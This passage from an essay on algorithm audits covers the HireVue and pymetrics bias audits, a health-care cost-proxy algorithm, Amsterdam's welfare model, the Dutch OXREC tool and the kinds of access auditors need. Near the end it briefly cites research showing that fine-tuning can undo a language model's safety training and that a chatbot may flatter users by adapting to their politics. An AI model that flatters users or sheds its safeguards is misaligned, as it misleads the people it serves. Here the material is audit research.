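The audit left out HireVue's custom assessments, which predict an outcome the employer chooses, such as sales or performance reviews. Geiger and colleagues add that HireVue did not allow the audit to cover facial analysis. ORCAA discussed facial features only as a worry people had raised in interviews, and noted that HireVue had already stopped building them into new models. The think tank Brookings points out in *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* that ORCAA worked from documents and conversations and did not analyse HireVue's data or test its models directly. It also considers the omitted models the most likely to produce biased results.

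ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues", but warned that the case it had studied was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. In a press release, HireVue quoted the conclusion and called the same case "a representative use case".

ORCAA encouraged HireVue to pick a challenging case because, in its experience, companies learn more from difficult examples. That was a reasonable motive, but an employer that buys a different HireVue assessment needs to know how the product usually performs, and it cannot learn that from one unusual, difficult case.

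The audit's most useful finding concerned videos that HireVue's software does not score. The software sends about 5% of videos to a human reviewer because they contain too little to score. Analysis prompted by the audit showed that this happened more often to candidates from some ethnic groups than from others, largely because minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know". An auditor who compared only the software's scores would have missed this difference.

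### What pymetrics and its auditors agreed to examine

The vendor pymetrics screens applicants through online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks. It builds models for individual employers. 50 to 100 of an employer's best performers in a job play the games, and pymetrics then trains a model to distinguish their play from that of a comparison group in its database. Applicants who play like the successful employees receive high scores.

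Before deploying a model, pymetrics tests it on a reference group, usually of more than 10,000 past players who have stated their race and sex. The company balances this group so that each category is equally represented. It promised that every model it deployed would have an impact ratio of at least 0.8 in this test, both when the top half of players advance and when only the top 30% do.

In the summer of 2020, a team led by Christo Wilson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, audited that promise. The title of *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, identifies the audit's target as the process that produces the models. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, followed in 2021 with a longer account of the audit's terms, methods and results.

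The university and the company signed a contract in March 2020. The auditors agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule, the use of the impact ratio to measure compliance, or the categories of race and sex. In return, they could publish unfavourable results after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem. The company could review their documents, but the auditors had the final say over the text. Only source code, data and internal manuals stayed confidential. In *Algorithm Audits*, Wilson published the contract, the budget and an agreement not to work for pymetrics' competitors. Pymetrics paid the university before seeing the findings, and the auditors did not tell the company in advance which tests they would run.

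The auditors had far more access than most outsiders get. They spent a day with staff, read internal documents and received eight notebooks, which are files that combine code with its results. One was the blank template that pymetrics' data scientists start from. Five came from projects that pymetrics picked at random from the previous six months, and another came from a project for a customer that had asked for extensive changes to the bias test. The eighth came with its full training and test data, and the auditors spent most of their time on it. Afterwards they watched a data scientist build and deploy a model, to confirm that the company worked as the notebooks suggested.

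### What the auditors found

Wilson and colleagues asked five questions:

- Did the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly? It did, for two categories of sex and five of race or ethnicity.
- Did the models use race or sex as an input? They did not, and the auditors found no obvious stand-ins for them, such as postcodes.
- Could a dishonest employer get a biased model past the test by supplying distorted data about its employees? The auditors tried to do this and failed.
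- Could a careless or malicious data scientist release a biased model? No software lock prevented it. However, staff had to complete a checklist of more than 100 questions and have a colleague review the model, which the auditors considered reasonable protection.
- Could the way pymetrics prepared its data distort the test? Some groups skipped more of the games than others, and pymetrics filled the gaps with the median value for all players. The auditors tried other ways of filling them, and the model still passed.

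The auditors concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to the substantial limits they had listed. As computer scientists, they did not judge whether the games measure real abilities or whether those abilities matter at work. They also did not test combinations of race and sex.

A model can pass an audit by race and an audit by sex but fail for a combination of the two. Suppose 100 people apply in each of four groups, and a screener advances 55 Black men, 40 Black women, 50 White men and 60 White women. The selection rates are 47.5% for Black applicants and 55% for White applicants, a ratio of 0.86. They are 50% for women and 52.5% for men, a ratio of 0.95. But the rates are 40% for Black women and 60% for White women, a ratio of 0.67.

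The auditors explained that pymetrics had been interested in studying combinations, but that US regulators did not require it. The auditors thought that choosing a less accurate model to meet a standard the regulations did not set could expose the company to a legal dispute. Geiger and colleagues find the law less clear. New York City, San Francisco and Canada explicitly prohibit discrimination against combinations, and US federal courts have disagreed on the issue. Federal guidance does not require employers to compare subgroups, but under that guidance, if a subgroup appears to be excluded, that may suggest discrimination.

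The audit also excluded the repeat checks that the company said it ran on real applicants, and this exclusion mattered more. The reference group consisted of past players who had chosen to state their race and sex, and the auditors could not directly check whether these players resembled the people who would apply for a particular job. They took some comfort from the company's claim that it replaced any model that failed the later checks.

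### "Independently audited"

A marketing paper from pymetrics (2023) compares an AI audit to the safety tests done on a new car before anyone drives it. The comparison suits the Northeastern audit quite well, because a crash test can show that a manufacturer's design and inspections are sound but does not measure how many accidents happen on the road.

The company's public statements were less careful. According to Geiger and colleagues, pymetrics advertised itself as independently audited and cited the 2021 paper. Its chief executive, Frida Polli, told Axios in *Taming the wild west of AI-based hiring* that the Northeastern team had audited the company's tests to ensure they had no disparate impact by race or gender. The team had actually checked that pymetrics tested each model for disparate impact in a reference group before deploying it.

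Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, criticised both the audit and the academic conference that published it. They objected that pymetrics had paid for the work and defined its scope, and that four of the paper's eight authors, including Polli, worked for the company. They doubted that anyone would have submitted the paper if the results had been bad. They also thought the four-fifths rule was a very narrow account of fairness, and accused the auditors of missing larger questions about employers' power over applicants.

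The auditors had anticipated some of this in their paper. They wrote that pymetrics' staff had contributed to the paper's background, design and discussion but had not changed the audit's methods or results, and that the audit team alone had written the original report. The fairness standard came from US regulators, and the auditors accepted that it might give compliance priority over other ideas of fairness. They also argued that the audit had worked largely because pymetrics had written down practices that an outsider could check, and they encouraged the company to publish its evidence on the games.

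The auditors' defence of their narrow scope is convincing, because a team that tries to settle every question about fair hiring may settle none. Publishing the exclusions also strengthens their case. Young and colleagues have a stronger argument about how pymetrics used the result. An employer who reads only "independently audited" cannot know that the auditors examined how pymetrics builds and tests its models but not how those models treated applicants for actual jobs.

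### What happened to real applicants

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) later filled part of that gap using pymetrics' records from December 2018 to December 2022. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could not edit or veto the research.

The researchers counted an applicant as selected if the model recommended them. Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from White applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio is 52.5 ÷ 58.3, or about 0.90, which is above 0.8. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier published similar pooled results.

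A pooled ratio can hide failures at individual jobs. Suppose one vendor screens applicants for a warehouse job and a finance job:

| Job | Black applicants advanced | White applicants advanced | Impact ratio of the less selected group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 (White applicants) |
| Finance | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 (Black applicants) |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

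Both jobs fail the four-fifths rule, in opposite directions, but the pooled result shows no disparity. The high selection rate in the warehouse does not help a Black applicant who wants to work in finance.

Federal guidelines also assess adverse impact job by job, so Bommasani and colleagues calculated a separate result for each position. They reported adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was too large to put down to chance. For the second condition they used a z-test, which compares the gap with the variation that chance would produce:

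z = difference in selection rates ÷ √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here p is the selection rate for the two groups combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group. A z of 1.96 or more meets the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. For the finance job, p is 0.4 and z is 0.2 ÷ √(0.4 × 0.6 × 0.02), or about 2.9, so the job fails both tests. The warehouse job has the same z.

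Running this test on hundreds of positions will produce some significant gaps by luck, so the researchers applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The method ranks the results from the least to the most likely to arise by chance and sets a limit for each rank. With 772 tests, the first result must have a probability below 0.05 ÷ 772, or about 0.00006, the second below twice that, and so on. The researchers accept the last result that meets its limit and all those ranked above it. On average, no more than about 5% of the accepted results should be false alarms.

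For Black applicants, the researchers could analyse 772 positions. Of these, 136 (17.6%) showed adverse impact before the correction and 82 (10.62%) after it. For Asian applicants, the corrected figure was 5.32% of 883 positions. The corrected figures are the better guide to how common the problem was. An enforcement agency might still want the longer, uncorrected list, since it can investigate an employer before deciding whether a gap was due to chance.

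The affected positions were popular, receiving 39,986 applications from Black applicants, or 25.87% of all applications from that group. This share is high partly because the test detects gaps more easily in large groups. If the models had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, another 11,513 of their applications would have gone forward.

Applications are easy to confuse with applicants. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, reported that 26% of Black applicants had applied to affected positions, but that figure is the share of their applications. The share of Black applicants who applied to at least one affected position was higher, at 30.70%.

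The pooled figures seem to have looked acceptable mainly because they mixed the affected positions with many others where the gap was smaller. Few positions had a large gap in the other direction, as only 0.5% showed adverse impact against White applicants. The pattern was therefore less symmetrical than Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, suggested when she told Dunham that the data roughly resembled a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs. Grouping positions by occupation hid the problem almost as well as pooling them all. The combined ratio fell below 0.8 only in architecture and engineering, where it was 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants.

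### The missing data on race

Only about 40% of the applicants in the records had stated their race. Employers decided whether pymetrics could ask, and applicants who were asked did not have to answer. Bommasani and colleagues did not guess the missing answers, and they left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race.

They expect their results to understate the total harm, because some of the missing applicants applied to affected positions, and some of the excluded positions probably had adverse impact too. That seems right for the number of people affected. It is less certain that the percentages are understated, because complete data would also add unaffected positions, and people who state their race may differ from those who do not.

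The researchers also could not measure how well anyone would have done the job or determine whether a less discriminatory model was available, so their results do not establish that any employer broke the law.

### Two studies, two questions

The studies are compatible because they examined different things. Wilson and colleagues checked whether pymetrics tested its models before deployment in the way it claimed, and found that it did. When Bommasani and colleagues examined how the models treated real applicants at each job, they found adverse impact at a substantial minority of positions.

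Real applicants may differ from the reference group. An employer might recruit its White applicants mainly from the universities its current staff attended, and its Black applicants from a wider range of places. If former classmates tend to play the games alike, the White applicants will resemble the staff more closely than White players in general do. A model's ratio could then fall from 0.85 in the reference group to 0.7 at this employer, even though pymetrics made no mistake in the test.

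Other differences may have contributed. The 2026 study covers models from before and after the audit, including models customised for particular employers, and Wilson and colleagues made no claim about those customised models. The audit also used different cut-offs, the top half and the top 30% of players, while the later study counted anyone who scored at least 0.5 out of 1.

The new figures show that the test before deployment was not enough to protect applicants at every job, and that an employer would have been wrong to treat the 2021 result as evidence about its own hiring. They do not show whether pymetrics' later checks failed. Those checks can find a problem only after people have applied, so even a model the company quickly replaced would leave its rejected applicants in the records.

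### Choosing the right level

Dividing the data into small groups can also hide a problem. Suppose the finance job is spread over ten branches, each with ten Black and ten White applicants, and every branch advances three of the Black applicants and five of the White ones. The ratio is 0.6 at every branch, but z is only about 0.9, so an auditor who tests the branches separately will find nothing significant. Combining the branches gives the original finance result, which fails.

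Auditors who choose the unit of analysis after seeing the data can therefore often choose the verdict. A sensible default is to combine applicants who compete for the same kind of job at the same employer, under the same model and cut-off. The branches should be combined if they meet those conditions, but the warehouse and finance jobs should be analysed separately.

Some harms are visible only when an audit covers more than one employer. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models that more than one company used, so an applicant could be rejected twice because of a single score. Different models also tended to make the same decision about an applicant. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If the decisions had been independent, each with the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3%.

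The researchers also had pymetrics run a sample of applicants through 495 of its models. At least 52 models recommended each of the 939 applicants with usable results. But in a simulation of more realistic applications, a person needed to apply to 25 positions to have a 99.9% chance of at least one recommendation, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. Some agreement between models is to be expected, since some people may suit fewer of the jobs, and the researchers had no separate measure of ability to rule this out. Still, an auditor who looked at one employer at a time could not have noticed the pattern.

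### The people who use the scores

An employer can change the system without changing the model. Customers of pymetrics could set their own cut-offs, which affect the impact ratio. Wilson and colleagues studied one model most closely, and it passed the four-fifths test at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile. An employer that interviewed only the top tenth of applicants would be using a cut-off at the 90th percentile, which is above that range and not covered by the company's promise.

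Hiring managers can also widen or narrow a gap that the software produces. Bommasani and colleagues did not know how managers used the recommendations. They treated "not recommended" as a rejection, which is plausible with an average of 2,404 applications per position, but they could not confirm it. If a company's managers read every application anyway, the adverse impact in the software's output might never reach the company's hiring decisions. Managers could also discriminate by favouring White candidates among those recommended, even if the model had a perfect ratio.

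Auditing the vendor and the employer separately may not be enough either. For *Data Patching*, Rahman, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) interviewed 41 people in Bangladesh who had struggled to use one institution's records at another, such as a qualification the second did not treat as equivalent. Often both institutions had followed their own rules, and the failure lay in the connection between them. The same could happen with hiring software, which the study does not cover. A vendor might correctly label a score "uncertain", and an employer might correctly follow its policy of interviewing only people marked "recommended", so nobody reviews the uncertain cases.

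### Which version, and for how long

Software changes, so an audit result also needs a date and a version. Wilson and colleagues limited their conclusions about pymetrics to the summer of 2020. By then the company had begun offering additional games that tested numerical and logical reasoning. The auditors had no data from these games, but they could see from the code that any model using them would still have to go through the bias test.

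Auditing a process can produce a result that covers many models. pymetrics had more than 600 active customer projects between January and October 2020, and no auditor could have examined every model by hand. The result of a process audit could reasonably extend to a new model, provided that the company built and tested it in the same way. If the company changed the test, or skipped it for one customer, the result would no longer apply.

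HireVue had different versions of its models in use at the same time. It removed facial features from existing models only when each came up for its annual review, so some candidates could still be assessed on them months after others no longer were. HireVue also changed its software in response to the audit. It began scoring very short answers automatically instead of sending them to a human reviewer, and it said this had closed the gap between ethnic groups. ORCAA accepted the company's account of such changes without checking them. The version HireVue went on to sell therefore differed from the one ORCAA had audited. It may well have been better, but no auditor had confirmed that.

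A common answer is to repeat the audit on a fixed schedule. Pymetrics tells applicants in *Understanding Your Assessment* that an outside firm, BABL AI, audits it every year to comply with New York City's law. An annual audit limits how old a result can get, but a vendor that retrains a model in February may use the new version for most of a year before anyone examines it. It would be safer for a result to expire on a set date or after any significant change to the model, the cut-off or the job, whichever comes first.

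A result can also go out of date while the software stays the same. If an employer starts advertising at different universities, last year's impact ratio describes applicants who no longer resemble the current ones. Only regular checks on new applicants will reveal this, and those checks may take a long time to produce a clear answer for a job with few applicants.

Brookings recommends that vendors keep the deployed versions of their models, along with the relevant data, for future auditors. The 2026 study shows why this is useful. Pymetrics could still run its old models, so the researchers could test what would have happened to people who had applied elsewhere. Even so, 61 of the 1,000 sampled applicants had no usable results because the company's computer systems had changed.

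The findings about pymetrics are also several years old. Another company acquired pymetrics in August 2022, and the data end that December, so the findings are weak evidence about what its software does today. They are still evidence about the people who applied between 2018 and 2022. An employer choosing software now can learn little from an audit the old version passed, but if it failed one, that may still matter to someone it rejected.

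## How an accurate audit can certify the wrong property

Someone who reads that a system passed an audit usually wants to know whether it is acceptable to use. A pass supports that conclusion only if five other things are true:

1. The system the auditor tested is the one in use, with the same version and cut-off.
2. The test data resemble the people the system will judge.
3. The measure tracks the harm that the audit names.
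4. The harm that the audit names is the one that matters.
5. The result still holds, despite any later changes to the model or the applicants.

An auditor can test the right version of an algorithm on the right people and do the arithmetic correctly, but still choose a measure that misses the harm, or measure a harm that is not the main problem.

### Validity and proxies

A measure is valid if it captures what it is meant to measure. Auditors and developers can rarely observe that directly, so they use a proxy, something easier to record that tends to rise and fall with it. Arrests are a proxy for crime, and managers' ratings for good work.

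A valid measure must be reliable, meaning that it gives similar results when repeated. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) describes an earlier audit of two products that predict personality, in which the scores changed substantially with irrelevant details such as a CV's file format. Personality does not depend on file format, so those scores cannot have been a valid measure of it. A reliable measure can still be invalid, however. Counting the words in a CV gives the same answer every time but reveals very little about how well its author would do the job.

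A proxy that works well on average can also mislead people who use it to compare groups, if its relationship to the property it stands for differs between those groups. The best-documented example comes from American health care.

### The health-care algorithm

Many US health systems run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and more appointments. Places are expensive, so the health systems use commercial software to find the patients who need the help most. By industry estimates, these tools score about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one of the most widely used.

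The software calculated a risk score from a patient's insurance claims from the previous year, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital in the study automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for its programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

The stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs, but the developer had built the model to predict how much each patient would cost in the coming year. That choice was reasonable because sicker patients generally cost more, insurers record costs precisely, and the programmes were partly meant to save money. Other companies, universities and public agencies had done the same.

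The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015, and compared the patients' scores with their actual costs and health. The model did well on cost but badly on health. Black patients with the median score went on to cost $5,147 a year, and White patients with that score cost $4,995. Among patients at the 97th percentile, however, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same score.

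The two results can both be true because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Every patient in the study had insurance, but insurance does not remove other barriers, such as distance from a clinic, time off work, distrust of doctors, or doctors who take a patient's pain less seriously. Suppose two people have equally severe diabetes. One sees a specialist every month and costs $10,000 a year, while the other cannot get time off work and costs $6,000. Even a model that predicts both bills perfectly will rank the second person as less in need of help.

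### How large the effect was

Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate the effect on patients. They compared White patients just above the 97th percentile with Black patients just below it, and swapped them whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They stopped once the patients on either side of the cutoff were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified for the programme rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

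People often quote this result as what a better algorithm would achieve. For example, *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) attributes it to replacing cost with a closer measure of need. The simulation shows how large the gap was, but it used patients' actual illnesses, which no model can predict perfectly. Obermeyer and colleagues also built new models from the hospital's data. When the model predicted total cost, 14.1% of the highest-risk group were Black, compared with 26.7% when it predicted flare-ups of chronic conditions. Changing the target therefore nearly doubled the Black share, but the increase was much smaller than in the simulation.

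The developer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of cost and health. By one measure, this reduced the bias by 84%.

### Which checks would have caught it

Before 2019, an auditor could have put the software through several respectable checks without finding anything wrong:

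| Check | What the auditor would have found |
|---|---|
| Does the model use race as an input? | No |
| Does it predict its target well? | Yes, by the usual measures of accuracy |
| Do Black and White patients with the same score go on to cost about the same? | Yes |
| Does it select Black patients at less than four-fifths of the rate for White patients? | No, it selects them at about 1.6 times the rate |
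| Are Black and White patients with the same score equally ill? | No, the Black patients are considerably sicker |

Comparing selection rates would have suggested bias against the wrong group. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the 97th percentile, so the impact ratio for White patients is about 0.63. An auditor who borrowed the four-fifths rule from employment law would have reported possible discrimination against White patients. The software selected Black patients more often because they were sicker, with an average of 1.9 active conditions against 1.2 for White patients. It still did not select them as often as their health warranted.

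Only the last check exposed the problem, because it compared the scores with something other than cost. Testing a cost prediction against actual costs assumes that cost is the right thing to predict. To test whether cost is a good proxy for patients' needs, an auditor has to measure those needs using a different source. Obermeyer and colleagues used diagnoses and laboratory results from medical records. The laboratory results are particularly useful because patients who rarely see a doctor may have undiagnosed illnesses.

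*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models*, which uses this kind of algorithm as an example, has auditors ask whether the target is an appropriate proxy for patients' needs. That is the right question, but the developer could have answered yes in good faith because cost and need are highly correlated. A yes would be harder to justify if the checklist also required evidence that the proxy works equally well for each group.

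The hospital also could not rely on its doctors to correct the scores. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%.

The difficulty extends beyond health care and older software. In September 2026, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* still called it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

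### Equal treatment by a tool that does not work

A valid measure of unequal treatment can't tell us whether a tool does its job. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and half of each group would be good at it. One screener advances the 50 capable men and the 50 capable women. Another picks 50 men and 50 women by lottery. A third advances only the people who would be bad at the job. All three have an impact ratio of 1, because the formula depends on how many people advance from each group, not on how well they would perform.

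Comparing error rates across groups does not solve this either, because the rates can be equal and still be far too high. A coin toss wrongly rejects half of the capable applicants in every group and wrongly advances half of the rest, so its false negative and false positive rates are both 50% in every group.

If an audit doesn't measure whether a screener picks good applicants, the employer may not notice that it is useless. An employer sees only the people it hires and never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. If most applicants could do the job reasonably well, hiring by lottery would produce an acceptable workforce. The law may not help either, because under the three-step test for unintentional discrimination, an employer has to justify a screening practice only after someone has shown a disparity.

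In mid-2025, Webster tested 13 versions of eight consumer AI services for this problem. In the first experiment, Webster asked each version to rate three invented CVs out of 100 for a suitable type of job, changing only the applicant's name and email address. On two of the CVs, xAI's Grok 3 gave Black, Hispanic and White men and women the same average score as it gave when there was no name. By that measure, it was the most even-handed service.

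The second experiment used the same CVs, without names, for the wrong jobs. For a post as a human resources manager, Grok 3 gave a score of 92 to someone who had worked in human resources, 92 to a call-centre manager from a bank, and 89 to a finance manager. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave them 83, 61 and 24. Webster calls Grok 3's pattern an "Illusion of Neutrality" because a system that barely distinguishes between applicants has little opportunity to treat groups differently.

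Grok 3 did give significantly different scores to stronger and weaker applications in the first experiment, so it was not completely indiscriminate. A model can also be competent and treat groups equally. GPT-4o was the best at matching people to jobs, and its average scores for the six groups stayed within about two points of each other on every CV. Webster used only three main CVs and free chatbots that newer models have since replaced, and did not test any employer's actual hiring software. The experiment shows that a tool can look fair for a bad reason, but it does not measure how often employers buy such tools.

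### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam came close to this situation with real welfare applicants. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes Smart Check, a model the city built to decide which applications needed investigation. The city left nationality, gender and age out of the model's inputs, but when it tested the model in 2022, applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one.

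Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains how the city's data scientists repaired the model. Among past applications that had deserved investigation, they gave more weight to those from Western nationals and less to those from non-Western nationals. They did the reverse for applications that had not deserved investigation. The gap between the two groups almost disappeared. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

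An auditor who stopped there would have reported that the model was fair and useful. The city ran a live pilot in 2023 on nearly 1,600 applications and checked both properties again. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at finding the applications that should have been flagged. It also wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men, and Dutch nationals more often than other applicants, the opposite of the original bias. The city ended the project that November.

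Smart Check shows that reducing a tool's bias may not make it more useful, although it is not a clean example of a fair but useless tool because the bias came back. More than half of the past cases in the training data had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports thinks this mismatch led the city to set the threshold for flagging too low. Reweighting the data by nationality could not have corrected that. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations but might not have removed the new bias.

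### Seven years of wrong risk scores

In February 2026, the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie JenV) published *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, which examines OXREC, a tool that estimates a person's risk of reoffending. Probation staff use the tool about 44,000 times a year to advise judges and prosecutors, according to NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026).

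Researchers had validated OXREC on Dutch offenders, but the probation service's software calculated it incorrectly. Since 2018 the software had swapped the formulas for prisoners and people not in prison. It also gave too little weight to drug problems. The inspectorate ran every possible combination of answers through the faulty and the correct calculations. About 21% of the combinations ended up in the wrong risk category for general reoffending, usually one that was too low, and about 6% did for violent reoffending. Real defendants are not spread evenly across these combinations, so the share of people affected could be higher or lower.

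Seena Fazel, one of OXREC's developers, told NL Times that the developers had no part in the faulty software and that the inspectorate had overstated its effect. In his simulation of 100,000 people, the average difference in predicted risk was about 1%. If overestimates and underestimates cancel out in that average, the errors for individuals could be much larger. The inspectorate found both overestimates and underestimates, averaging 6.2 and 4.9 percentage points for general reoffending.

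Earlier concerns about OXREC were about a different property. In 2020 Gijs van Dijck, a Dutch professor, warned that it might lead to ethnic profiling. The inspectorate shares that worry because the tool uses a person's income and neighbourhood. It also criticises the probation service for never measuring the effect. But even a thorough comparison of ethnic groups would probably not have uncovered the swapped formulas. The inspectorate found them by comparing the software's code with the published method, which is a check on function and requires no data about ethnicity.

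### Is a narrow audit worse than none?

Audit-washing means using a weak or narrow audit to make a doubtful system look approved. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* compares it to greenwashing, in which a company gains a reputation for sustainability through trivial steps. The think tank argues that a poor audit is at best meaningless and at worst an excuse for the harm it was supposed to reduce.

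One of its examples is a privacy assessment that Google submitted to the US Federal Trade Commission. The assessment suggested perfect compliance, but during the same period courts ruled against Google in several cases, some of which suggested that it had broken federal wiretapping law. Such assessments compare a company with its own goals instead of an outside standard, so a company can pass while breaking the law.

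Its main case study, Facebook's civil rights audit of 2020, fits the term less well. The auditors criticized the company, calling some of its decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". Facebook promised to adopt more of their proposals but not all of them, and nobody could compel it to do more. That is a failure of enforcement, and the audit gave the company's critics better evidence than they had before.

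Ragnedda and Ruiu describe a related problem they call "bias laundering", which can happen even when everyone involved acts honestly. An institution makes a political choice about what to predict, engineers turn it into a technical target, and an auditor confirms that the system meets the target. The original choice then reaches the public with the auditor's authority behind it. The health-care algorithm could easily have gone through this process.

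These arguments are about audits that are badly done or badly aimed. A narrow audit can avoid both faults and could still leave people worse off if they take a pass as evidence of something the audit didn't test. Suppose 100 hiring tools are on sale, and half of them pick good employees. If 40 of the useful tools and 40 of the useless ones pass a bias audit, then half of the tools that pass are useful, the same share as before. The pass gives a buyer evidence about bias but none about usefulness.

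A pass could even be a bad sign. If tools that barely distinguish between applicants are more likely to pass, perhaps 45 of the useless tools would pass and 30 of the useful ones. Only 30 of the 75 approved tools, or 40%, would then be useful.

In both cases the audit still helps buyers avoid the tools that failed. A narrow audit is worse than none only if enough buyers take a pass as proof that a tool works and skip a trial they would otherwise have run.

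### How people read a pass

Defenders of narrow audits argue that a limited finding is sound as long as the auditor states its limits. This is a good defence of the auditor, but stating the limits protects other people only if they see those limits along with the result. HireVue and pymetrics both left important limits out of their publicity.

Published results can also stay in place after later evidence contradicts them. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry for Smart Check still states that the model treats groups more equally than the existing process and identifies suspicious applications better than staff. That fairly summarized the tests before the pilot, but the pilot contradicted both claims. Although the entry gives the model's status as "Out of use", someone who read only about its advantages would not learn what the pilot found.

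There seems to be little direct evidence on what readers infer when an algorithm passes an audit. The nearest research is about labels and certificates, and *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) reviews some of it. In one study, seals of approval on shopping websites increased customers' trust. Another found that labels had no effect, possibly because people did not understand them. A 2024 study of AI certification labels also found no effect, and its researchers suggested that a label may help a system people distrust but add nothing once they already trust it.

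In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, a 2025 interview study of AI labels, one interviewee separated trust in AI in general from trust in a label about a model's performance. Most did not say which kind they meant. This could mean that people don't distinguish between the two, but the interviewees might have done so easily if asked.

None of this settles the argument about audit-washing. If labels have no effect on trust, a narrow audit can't mislead or reassure many people. If labels do increase trust, it matters what people are trusting the system to do, and a general question about trust will not reveal that. A better experiment would offer employers the same hiring tool with no audit, with the words "independently audited", or with a statement that the auditor compared selection rates and did not test job performance. The researchers could then ask employers whether they think the tool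 picks good employees, and see how many still want to test it before buying.

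## What auditors are allowed to see

Several of the faults described so far came to light because somebody had unusual access. Obermeyer and colleagues had patients' medical records, and the Dutch inspectorate had the probation service's code. An auditor with a clear criterion and the right target may still be unable to reach a conclusion, because the organisation that runs a system usually decides what outsiders may see.

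### Three kinds of access

With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to a system and see its outputs. This is enough for a paired test of a CV screener, which compares the results for CVs that differ only in the name. The test can prove that the screener reacts to names, but finding no difference in 1,000 pairs is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because nobody can try every possible CV. The auditor also learns nothing about the real applicants or what the developer knew.

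With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's internals, such as its code and its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes tests that this access makes possible. The auditor can calculate how a small change in each part of an input would alter the output, and use this to search for inputs that make the model fail. The auditor can also train the model a little further to see whether a harmful ability that the developer suppressed comes back. In several studies, training on a few harmful examples undid most of a language model's safety training.

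Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that may flatter its users by adapting to their politics. A black-box auditor can only hold sample conversations and look for flattery, but a white-box auditor can check whether the model's internal state differs between conservative and liberal users. If no classifier can use that state to tell the two groups apart, the chatbot is unlikely to be adapting to them. These techniques are imperfect, and they don't show how people use the system.

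With outside-the-box access, the auditor can examine the model's training data, design documents, logs and internal tests, and talk to staff. These sources show what the developer was trying to do. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes a version of Facebook's news feed from around 2017 that gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes when ranking posts. This unintentionally promoted emotional content, but the company did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it only from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had read the design documents could have questioned the weighting much earlier. But documents can't show how the finished model behaves, because developers can train very different models from the same data.

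For a CV screener, the match between question and access looks like this:

| Question | Access needed | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Does changing only the name change the score? | Black-box | Whether real applicants differ in other ways that affect their scores |
| Do the men and women who applied advance at the same rate? | Outside-the-box (records of applicants and results) | Why the rates differ |
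| Can an odd CV fool the model? | Black-box for trial and error, white-box for a thorough search | Whether anyone would send such a CV |
| Does the model infer an applicant's sex from other details? | White-box | Whether this affects the score |
| What did the developer train the model to predict? | Outside-the-box | How the finished model behaves |
| Did the vendor already know about a fault? | Outside-the-box (internal tests and staff) | Whether the vendor looked for the right faults |

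Writers use these labels differently. Casper and colleagues, for instance, count source code as outside-the-box access. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor saw.

### How much access is enough

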